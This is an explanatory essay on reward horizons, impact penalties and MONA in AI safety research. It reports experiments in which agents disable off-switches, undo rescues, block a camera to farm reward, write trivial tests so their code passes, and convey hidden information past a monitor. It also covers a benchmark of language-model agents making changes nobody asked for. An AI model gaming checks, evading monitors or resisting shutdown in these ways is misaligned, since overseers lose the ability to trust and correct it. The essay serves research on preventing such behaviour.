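*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) describes how a planning horizon that is too short or too long can cause problems for a self-driving car. If the horizon is too short, the car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign. That wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively, perhaps making the road less safe. If the horizon is too long, the car may drive well below the speed limit to save fuel or to prepare for a congested junction miles ahead. This could lead to road rage, poorly coordinated traffic and accidents.

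The example is hypothetical, but physics supports the first half. A car travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h) that plans one second ahead takes account of a stop sign only from 14 metres away. To stop in that distance, it has to slow by 7 metres per second every second, which is close to an emergency stop. With a five-second horizon, it has 70 metres and can brake gently, slowing by 1.4 metres per second every second.

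Which side effects a system overlooks depends on what its reward leaves out. A car that plans far ahead drives slowly if its reward counts fuel and its own delays but not the time and patience of the drivers behind it. Including those drivers in the reward would encourage the car to keep up with traffic, even with the same planning horizon.

Gilbert and colleagues conclude that neither a longer nor a shorter horizon is inherently good or bad, and that the right choice depends on the activity. They want designers to document the options they considered and rejected. They add that a longer horizon gives the agent more of the world to account for. For example, researchers have lengthened a recommendation system's horizon so that it responds to what keeps content providers, as well as users, on a platform.

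### Charging an agent for its impact

Designers could try to move an agent into the left column by adding everything it might damage to its reward, but nobody can list all of those things. Researchers have therefore looked for a general charge for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward as

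r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the real state has departed from s′, and β sets how heavily that departure is penalized.

Penalizing irreversible actions is more flexible than banning them. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, so a ban would rule out omelettes however much people wanted them. With a suitable β, the agent breaks the eggs because the reward for an omelette outweighs the penalty, but it doesn't walk through a vase to save a few seconds.

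Measuring an agent's side effects against the wrong baseline can create new harms. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines in grid worlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. In one of these worlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. When the baseline was the starting state, the eaten sushi counted as a departure from it, so agents using the more sensitive measures of departure took the sushi off the belt before the person could eat it.

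An inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, avoids this problem because the person eats the sushi in that state too. But it causes trouble when the agent's task is to rescue a vase that is about to fall off the belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a departure from the baseline as long as it is intact. In several versions of the experiment, the agent collected its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

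Under a stepwise inaction baseline, the agent compares the result of its latest action with what would have happened if it had done nothing for that one step. The penalty for each change applies only once, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue afterward.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. The agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but defining an equivalent for every task is hard.

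### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of departure is how hard it would be for the agent to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action makes that impossible, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which considers every state the agent might want to reach:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

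The sum runs over all |S| states y. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y. It equals γᵣᴺ if the shortest route takes N steps, where γᵣ is a separate discount factor, and 0 if there is no route. If outcomes are random, R is an average. The agent is penalized for making states harder to reach and gets no credit for making them easier to reach.

For example, suppose γᵣ = 0.99 and an action moves some state from 10 steps away to 20. The state's reachability falls from 0.904 to 0.818, which adds 0.086 to the sum. Making the state permanently unreachable would add 0.904. With γᵣ = 1, the agent is penalized only for making states permanently unreachable.

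Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a world where a box blocks the way to a goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it somewhere the agent can move it again. Under every baseline, agents penalized using the simplest measure took the short route, while those penalized using relative reachability took the longer one. With the stepwise baseline, the relative reachability agents also avoided interfering with the sushi and left the rescued vase intact.

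These agents had advantages they wouldn't have outside a simulation. They could use a perfect model to predict what would happen if they did nothing. The researchers also chose each β by checking a hidden score of what the designers really wanted, and if designers could write down such a score, they could use it as the reward. Relative reachability also takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly, because it compares every pair of states, and a world with 1,000 states has a million pairs.

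Oddly, when an agent damages many similar things, the measure penalizes each one less than the last. Suppose a room contains 100 vases that the agent can break but not mend, with γᵣ = 1. Half of the possible states have the first vase intact, so the penalty for breaking it is 0.5. The penalty is 0.25 for the second and 0.125 for the third. After breaking ten vases, the agent could break the other ninety for a total penalty of less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them, which might help.

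### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the agent's ability to achieve other goals instead of its ability to reach other states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, starts with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the most discounted reward it could collect on goal i after taking action a in state s. It then maximises

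R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The top of the fraction is the total change in what the agent could achieve, compared with a stepwise inaction baseline. The bottom adjusts for the size of the auxiliary rewards, and λ sets the price.

Random auxiliary goals can help protect a vase even though none of them mentions one, because a change such as wedging a crate in a corner affects many goals at once. In the experiments, as few as five random goals were enough.

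The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. But penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people want.

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five grid worlds. The agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The full method includes rollouts, which are short simulations of doing nothing.

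| Agent | Harms it failed to avoid |
|---|---|
| Full method | None |
| Without rollouts | Off-switch |
| Inaction baseline | Vase |
| Starting-state baseline | Off-switch, pallet |
| Charge for losses only | Off-switch |
| Relative reachability | Off-switch, vase |
| No charge | Crate, person, off-switch |

Relative reachability did worse here because this version used an inaction baseline and penalized only losses of reachability. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests if it used their method's baseline and penalized absolute changes, as their method does. So the results are better evidence for those two design choices than for measuring goals instead of states.

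### How delayed effects slip through

The version without rollouts fails to protect the off-switch because disabling the switch has a delayed effect. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ) for that goal. Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step.

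At γ = 0.99 these values are 100 and 99, so the agent's penalty before scaling is 1. But if the agent kept doing nothing, it would shut down and the second value would be 0, so the penalty should be 100.

This difference can change what the agent does. Multiplying by λ = 0.67 and dividing by the 99 in the formula turns the penalty of 1 into about 0.007 and the penalty of 100 into about 0.68. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 0.67 for ending the episode, which leaves 0.33. Disabling the switch to reach the goal is therefore worthwhile when the penalty for doing so is 0.007, but not when it is 0.68.

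The one-step comparison underestimates the effect because Qᵢ is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal perfectly from the next step onward. An outcome that the agent could still prevent at the next step therefore hardly affects the comparison.

An inaction rollout removes this assumption. The agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and also simulates doing nothing from the beginning. It then compares the values at the end of the two simulations. In the off-switch example, the agent is still on in one simulation and off in the other, so the penalty is the full 100. Turner and colleagues ran their rollouts to the ninth step of episodes that lasted at most 20 steps.

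A comparison at a single moment still misses anything that happens later. The 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues instead compares the two simulations at every future step, giving the comparison k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ. A lasting effect that first appears after k steps therefore receives a total weight of γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, that is 0.61 after 50 steps but only 0.05 after 300. So the penalty has its own effective horizon, which must be long to protect against slow damage, even when the task is short.

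Rollouts also miss some delayed effects when the task requires the action that causes them. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open the door to leave a house and go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase.

When the agent considers opening the door, the rollout correctly predicts the broken vase, because the simulated agent does nothing after opening the door. Suppose this adds a penalty of 5 units, which the agent can't avoid because it has to open the door to do its task. Once it is outside, doing nothing would still lead to a broken vase, so the breakage is now part of the stepwise baseline. Walking away adds no further penalty, and closing the door would not remove the original one, so the agent leaves the door open if closing it takes even a little time.

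A method that penalizes any change, such as attainable utility preservation, would make this worse. Closing the door saves a vase that would otherwise break, which counts as a change, so the method would penalize the agent for closing it.

### Future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues solve the door problem by running the baseline from the start of the episode. In that baseline the agent never leaves the house and the vase stays intact, so leaving the door open costs the agent something and closing it avoids the cost. Their future-tasks method uses a bonus instead of a penalty, and a harmful side effect reduces the bonus. In a world without chance, the bonus is

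β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that people will next want task i, such as putting flowers in the vase. Completing that task takes nᵢ steps from the agent's current state and n′ᵢ steps from the baseline state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then, and β sets how much future tasks matter.

Suppose the task with the flowers would take 5 steps from the baseline state. If the agent's actions increase that to 8, the task contributes γ⁸ instead of γ⁵. If the agent breaks the vase, the task contributes nothing.

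Taking the maximum removes the agent's incentive to interfere with other people. Without a baseline, an agent would gain by taking someone's meal, because it might later need the food for a task. With the baseline, the person has already eaten the meal, so tasks that need it add nothing to the bonus, whatever the agent does. Krakovna and colleagues prove that following the baseline maximises this bonus in any deterministic environment. In such environments, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

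The bonus gives the agent a limited reason to care about what happens after its current task. The agent cares only that the possible next tasks remain as achievable as they would have been, not which one comes next.

The experiments included the sushi and box worlds, a vase in the agent's way, and a puzzle with coins and boxes. Collecting a coin is irreversible, so the puzzle tests whether an agent that has to make some permanent changes will avoid unnecessary ones. The figures below show the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

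| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Puzzle, 2 boxes | Puzzle, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with a baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with a baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes, but the neural network handled it and prevented about two-thirds of the side effects.

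Running the baseline from the start brings back offsetting, where an agent might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every step that the vase is safe, instead of only for the rescue. This requires designers to specify the task correctly, which is easier than listing everything the agent should leave alone.

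Random events are harder to deal with. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let that happen, but should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases, so it has to know which case it is in. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

### Small effects, large penalties

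If the penalty is too low, the agent causes the harm anyway, and if it is too high, the agent won't do its job. Under attainable utility preservation, an agent with a penalty weight λ above 1 never reaches a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, because the penalty for ending the episode is λ. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful.

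Dividing the penalty by the agent's total ability can make a concentrated harm look trivial. Suppose an agent has 30 auxiliary goals of equal value and an action ruins one of them completely. With λ = 0.67, the penalty is 0.67/30, or about 0.022. With 3,000 goals it would be 0.0002, and the agent would ruin that goal for almost any gain. Sampling causes a similar problem. Krakovna and colleagues estimated the future-tasks bonus from ten possible tasks at a time. If a harm affects one task in a thousand, about 99% of such samples will miss it, although the average over many samples should still count it correctly.

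The opposite problem is penalizing trivial effects. Turner and colleagues found that a low γ for the auxiliary goals led to large penalties just for moving. With a short horizon, the value of an auxiliary goal depends on what is within a few steps of the agent, so walking across a room changes it a lot. With a longer horizon, the agent's position matters less, but permanent damage still matters. In the crate world, the best γ was about 0.996, an effective horizon of 250 steps. A γ closer to 1 did worse because the agent needed more experience to learn the values of the auxiliary goals.

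A designer might instead exempt changes below some threshold. With a stepwise baseline, the agent could then do serious damage through a series of small changes. If changes below 0.01 aren't penalized, a harm of 1 unit spread evenly over 125 steps incurs no penalty, because each step adds only 0.008. Measuring against a baseline that runs from the start would capture the accumulated harm.

The agent's horizon also affects how large the penalty should be. In the warehouse, when the reward leaves out the workshop, building the shelves is worth 1.8 units more than ordinary work at γ = 0.9 and about 90 units more at γ = 0.99. A one-time penalty of 10 units for blocking the corridor would stop the robot with γ = 0.9 but not the one with γ = 0.99. So designers who lengthen an agent's horizon may also have to raise its impact penalty. They could instead apply a penalty at every step that the change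 lasts, but then offsetting becomes a problem again.

### SafeLife

Most of these grid worlds have only dozens of possible states. Turner also tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have, so a small disturbance can spread unpredictably. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in certain places or for removing red ones. Green cells do not affect the reward, and the side-effect score measures how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

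Turner used a single auxiliary goal. A small neural network learned to compress each view of the game into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. This reward contained no instruction to protect green cells. He compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm on the task reward alone.

On an easy building task, the penalised agent caused 28% of the side effects of the unpenalised one. On a harder version with more green cells, it caused 63% and earned less reward. When the task was to remove red cells, it still caused about three-quarters of the side effects. The best result came in a world where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, with the penalised agent causing 39% of the side effects and earning 11% more reward. Turner suspects the penalty may have helped the agent learn the task.

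He also tested a simpler penalty for any difference from the starting layout. It prevented more side effects than attainable utility preservation on two tasks where nothing moved by itself, but the agent earned less reward. In the world with random new cells, the agent wandered erratically and usually earned nothing, probably because it was penalized for changes it hadn't made, which is the problem with starting-state baselines.

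The results show that the method can work outside tiny worlds, but Turner evaluated the agents on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, although the penalised agents still did better than the unpenalised ones. At the highest values of λ, the agent stopped moving. The formula also compared each action with doing nothing for a single step, so the off-switch problem could still arise. Scoring stopped at the end of the episode, so the tests did not measure damage that appears later.

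### Language-model agents

These penalties are difficult to apply to a language-model agent. An agent that handles email and calendars, for example, has no short list of states, and a rollout would have to predict how people will react to a message. Research on supervising advanced AI still draws on these ideas, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the formula for attainable utility preservation. For office work, though, defining what the user has permitted may be more practical.

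*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects with SABENCH, a set of 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the permitted changes, and any other change, apart from minor bookkeeping, counts as collateral damage. For example, if a user asks an agent to reply to a customer about an outage and the agent also comments on the linked internal ticket, that comment is collateral damage. SABENCH doesn't penalize the agent for such changes.

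Eleven models each attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the runs caused collateral damage. Among runs counted as meeting the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. That includes every run on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, because those runs counted as successful whatever the agent did. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage.

The models did worst when a request was ambiguous. For example, if a user asked for "Alice's Q3 Plan email" to go to a colleague and there were two such emails, the model was supposed to ask which one. Despite explicit instructions to ask, the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs on ambiguous tasks. A longer planning horizon probably wouldn't have helped much, since the model could already see both emails and the instruction.

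Success rates were a poor guide to how often a model caused collateral damage. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 caused damage in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Damage was about twice as common as in simpler settings when the item to change was part of a series or thread, or had related records in another tool. All of these models have successors, so current rates may differ.

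Each run ended after at most 16 steps, and the score covered only what the agent changed in that time. An authorised change that caused trouble a week later would not count as collateral damage. A permission list can also discourage an agent from repairing damage, much as a stepwise baseline does in the door example. If an agent moves a meeting as requested and unexpectedly confuses the guests, its apology would count as collateral damage unless the list allowed it.

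## Training experiments that vary how far ahead reward reaches

SABENCH tested finished models, so its results can't show how much of the damage came from their training horizon. Researchers can measure this by training the same learner several times on the same rewards, changing only how much later rewards count towards earlier actions.

### An agent that plays against its own past

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, adapted the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Their agent plays against its own previous move, which it can't see. Its reward at each step is:

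| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 now and loses it 1 at the next step, like a milder version of the button in *Open Problems with Myopia*. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates gets 0. With a discount factor γ, cooperating is better if γ is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, so a learner that worked as intended would defect. They counted cooperating more often than defecting as a failure.

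A simple policy-gradient learner almost always passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop like the one that culled the stamp collectors, leaving the rewards and the learners' γ unchanged. The loop trained many learners in parallel and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, ranking them by their reward at the last step of the period. With this loop, large populations often failed the test, especially when replacements were frequent.

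Part of the explanation is that the outer loop selects for results over a longer period than the learners' own training does. But some populations failed even with a cull after every step, when the two periods were the same length. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop was then exploiting a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which raises its current reward. As a check, they replaced the culls with an outer loop that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the period. This produced cooperation only when the period was longer than one step.

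The correlation can also lead to cooperation without any outer loop. Q-learning estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, the agent cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time in three runs out of five. If its previous moves were evenly mixed, the estimates would settle at 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But the agent tends to repeat itself, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. In the three failed runs, the two estimates stayed close together and the agent kept cooperating.

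An agent can therefore give up reward now for more reward later even though its objective gives the later reward no weight. This partly supports the commenter who expected policy-gradient training to remove such restraint unless developers also select among whole policies. The Q-learning runs are an exception because they showed restraint without any such selection. They also show why cooperation in a test like this is poor evidence that an agent cares about the future.

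Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a prediction task. A model guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. If it guesses above 0.5 for one, its expected squared error on that number rises by at least 0.25, but the other number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Ordinary training almost never led the model to accept the larger immediate error in order to reduce the later one, while training with an outer loop often did.

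The proposed remedy rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although populations of ten with a cull after every step still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

### A recommender that changes its users

The same researchers simulated a news service in which a recommender learns to predict which type of article each user will click. Its accuracy can improve either because it gets better at predicting users or because users become easier to predict. In the simulation, putting a topic at the top of the page makes a user more interested in it. Users who like the top article come back more often, and the others come back less often.

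Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with an outer loop and 20 without. With the loop, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Rotating the recommenders didn't help here.

The outer loop increased these changes only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. Below that level, recommenders trained with the loop changed their users less than those trained without it. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence. The evidence isn't conclusive, though, because users who have changed are easier to predict, so the changes themselves raise accuracy.

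The ordinary recommenders also changed their users, because every recommendation in the simulation changes the user who receives it. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change people's preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer systems with no incentive to change preferences over systems that try to preserve them, since people also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument. Shortening how far ahead reward reaches therefore removes one reason for a system to cause a side effect but gives it no reason to avoid one.

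### Giving up accuracy on the next word

Language models begin with training that has a very short reach, because it scores each predicted token separately. Later training often scores whole responses, which could teach a model to choose an early word for the sake of later ones. In late 2022, two researchers looked for signs that models sacrifice accuracy on the current token to benefit later ones.

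One experiment gave language models more than 1,000 prompts that offered two options, each labelled with a neutral letter, and told the model to pick either with equal probability. In the test prompts, one option was harmless and the other was abusive or false. An accurate model should give each letter a probability of about 50%. Three of the four InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had fine-tuned from GPT-3, clearly favoured the letter of the harmless option. The original GPT-3 models stayed close to 50%, as did the InstructGPT models when both options were harmless or both were toxic.

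A model that considers only the next token could also produce this result, because the letter appears in the prompt beside the offensive text and the model could learn to avoid letters that appear beside such text. The researchers had expected the result to show that the models were looking past the letter to the words they would have to write next, but later realised that it didn't. The 1,000 prompts were also weaker evidence than their number implies, because they came from combining about 32 sets of options with about 25 templates. Most of the fine-tuned models had learned by imitating human-written answers and highly rated samples, a method that still scores each token against a given text.

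A better test would compare prompts that call for only the letter with prompts that lead the model to repeat the whole option. If a model avoided the offensive option more strongly with the second kind of prompt, concern for later tokens would be a more natural explanation. The researchers had begun this follow-up when they published.

Their readers disagreed about what such a test could establish. One pointed out that if a prompt describes an assistant that never says anything offensive, an accurate next-token predictor will avoid the offensive option, with or without the letters. He thought a model that avoids such text should count as myopic in every case or in none. Another argued that GPT-3 must look past the next token, since choosing between "a" and "an" requires some idea of the noun that follows. The researchers replied that using a later word to predict the present one better isn't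 a sacrifice. In the terms used here, it shows foresight but is not evidence about weight either way.

A third objection was mathematical. The usual measure of a model's error on a text is the sum

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) − …

where each term scores one token x given the tokens before it. The true probabilities minimise every term separately, so they also minimise the sum. A perfect predictor that reads a text written by someone else has nothing to gain by doing worse on one token to do better on the next.

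This is correct, but it applies only to text the model didn't write. When a score depends on the model's own words, as it does in reinforcement learning on whole responses, an early word can make the later ones easier. The endless string of "blahs" is an example. Even then, the trade covers a few sentences. One reader doubted that it corresponds to myopia over the periods in which actions have consequences, and another wanted to reserve "non-myopic" for a model that gives something up to benefit a later episode.

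### Short reach with an overseer's foresight

A learner trained only on immediate reward will often be useless at long tasks. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA tries to keep the short reach and get the foresight from an overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the discounted rewards of all later steps to the immediate reward rᵢ. MONA replaces them with a single term and favours the action that maximises

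rᵢ + Aᵢ

Aᵢ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes more than one step to earn a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by making a bad action look good.

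They compared the two methods in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods in the language-model tasks.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024, first writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes a program to pass them. A grader scores the tests for correctness but not for coverage. The program's score depends on the share of these tests it passes, and counts ten times as much as the score for the tests.

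In the loan task, the same kind of model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after reading only the summary. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded decision always matches nationality but matches the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. A right decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

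The third setting is a four-by-four grid called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the episode ends when a camera detects the box going in. But the agent earns 1 for every box, so it can earn more by interfering with the camera. The approval comes from calculating how well an agent that behaves as intended would do from each position.

The Camera Dropbox percentages in the table below are for neural-network agents. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports them from Google DeepMind's released results.

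| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Higher score on its own tests, lower on independent tests | Lower score on its own tests, higher on independent tests |
| Loans | Above 0.4, falling sharply if the nationality is switched | About 0.4, unaffected by the switch |
| Camera Dropbox | 91.5% interference, 7.7% intended behaviour | 0.0% interference, 99.9% intended behaviour |

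With ordinary training, the model in the coding task learned to write tests that its programs could pass without solving the problem. In the loan task, it learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. The monitor caught almost none of this, and average penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 under both methods.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, though. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the model still conveyed the information covertly. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. How far ahead the reward reached determined whether the model used the information, and the model's earlier habits probably explain why it did so covertly.

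Rewards that reached further ahead didn't always lead agents to learn a scheme. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a series of auctions between two agents, expecting ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents found several ways to coordinate and earned more when they did, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits. Training with MONA produced the same behaviour. The researchers blame the training setup, which had longer episodes and two agents learning at once.

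### How far the reward can reach before trouble starts

Camera Dropbox is small enough that the researchers could vary the reach of the reward from 1 step to 50. With accurate approval, agents with a reach of one step did what the designers intended. Agents began blocking the camera once the reach was long enough to connect that action with the reward it made possible. When blocking the camera took more boxes, they began doing so only at a longer reach.

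The researchers then added random errors to the approval. With large errors, an agent with a one-step reach often failed at the task, but a somewhat longer reach made up for this. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, told AXRP podcast host Filan that a reach of roughly 5 to 15 steps still gave the intended behaviour. Filan objected that people's mistakes aren't random. Lindner agreed that consistent errors could do more harm, particularly if they favoured the early steps of a hack.

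A longer reach also doesn't guarantee more reward. Suppose one path yields 1, −10 and 100 over three steps and another yields −1, 10 and −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that counts all three steps takes the first path again. Because of cases like this, Farquhar and colleagues can't prove that a shorter reach rules out any particular class of hacks, only that training no longer gives the agent a reason to look for them.

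### When the overseer's foresight fails

MONA depends on approval that reflects the overseer's judgement rather than the results. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave each summary to a copy of the model that was no longer being trained, had the copy make the decision, and used the copy's score as the approval. The hidden use of nationality came back because the model being trained learned to write summaries that swayed the copy. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if the overseer consults a prediction market, since traders might notice that a summary will lead to a high score without explaining why.

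Filan describes three kinds of overseer. The first doesn't realise that an odd early step will lead to a high reward, so has no reason to approve it. The second sees the whole plan, including the harmful part, and rejects it. The third causes trouble because it correctly predicts the good result but misses how the agent will get it. For example, an agent might hand part of its work to a company or program that reliably meets its targets by means the overseer can't see. Lindner thinks it is uncommon for an overseer to predict the result but miss the method, though he accepts that a prediction market could produce this combination.

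Approving a plan without foreseeing its harm seems more common when the harm is a side effect. People regularly approve projects because they expect a profit, without tracing where the waste will go. An overseer who can predict next year's harvest but knows nothing about aquifers would approve heavy pumping, and MONA would train the controller to pump.

Filan also questioned why MONA worked in the coding task. Trivial tests are still correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would score them as highly as thorough ones. Lindner answered that the model did not initially tend to write trivial tests and that the grader, another language model, probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions. The team hadn't tried a grader that rewarded correctness alone. Some of the success may therefore have come from a lucky bias in the grader, although ordinary reinforcement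 learning with the same grader led to trivial tests.

MONA offers no protection against hacks that take a single step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised the test questions and returned memorised answers. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Lindner argues more generally that people can catch a one-step trick more easily, because an agent has fewer ways to mislead them in one step than in ten.

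### What the agent doesn't learn

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn a long plan unless the overseer can judge its steps to be good. This rules out both harmful and brilliant plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts but turned out to be excellent. They think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for an agent trained with MONA to produce such a move.

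Filan, who follows computer Go, considers this example too pessimistic. Lee Sedol and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of strong players might have approved it. Other discoveries by Go programs, especially in the opening, make sense to people only after about ten more moves. He suggested training a Go program with approval from a good amateur, to see how far the program could surpass its overseer.

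The agent can surpass its overseer to some extent. If the approval for an action equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterward, the agent picks whichever action would be best if the expert did the rest. Farquhar and colleagues show that such an agent will do at least as well as the expert. Lindner compares this to supervising research, where he can often recognise a good proposal that he would never have thought of.

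How large this drawback is depends partly on what counts as a step. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the agent can't do catastrophic harm or start something that people couldn't reverse. A research agent might work for an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of working for a day and receiving a score for its results. The agent could still do a lot of minor damage in an hour, which the overseer would have to notice. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still find and fix most reward hacking. Today's agents are much more capable than those systems were.

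### Replacing the ideal overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from an agent that already knew how to do the task properly. Real overseers won't have such an agent. Heath, an independent researcher, replaced the agent with two classifiers, one trained to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval.

In Heath's best run, the agent never interfered with the camera but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the original approval. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. An agent that has hardly learned to push boxes is unlikely to have learned to block a camera with them, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the classifiers made good overseers. Heath attributes the result to too little training. His work also doesn't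 independently replicate the contrast between 91.5% and 0.0%, because he took those figures from the released data instead of retraining the agents.

### From two steps to long tasks

Experiments by Krueger and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues show that changing only how far ahead reward reaches can change behaviour. They don't establish how often this would happen in ordinary training, because the researchers designed settings in which an unwanted strategy existed and earned high reward. In Camera Dropbox, for instance, each step carries a penalty of 0.01, so the reward for a second box would offset 100 extra steps, and an episode lasts at most 50.

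The language models in these experiments took only two steps, while some current agents act for a hundred rounds before receiving a reward. MONA's designers expect multi-step hacks in that kind of training. A longer task allows many more schemes, but a scheme that needs more steps is harder for training to find, as the auctions suggest. By contrast, the standard method of training chatbots on human ratings usually scores one response at a time, and Lindner describes it as already similar to MONA.

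The experiments provide the least evidence about goals that extend beyond the episode. In the language-model tasks, the reward never reached past the end of the episode, and nobody measured what the models would give up for a later episode. Krueger and colleagues did test for effects beyond the learner's own score, but the policy in their game was a single adjustable number, which could drift towards cooperation but couldn't represent a goal. A large model starts with extensive knowledge about the future and habits from earlier training, so it could still develop long-run goals in the ways theory suggests.

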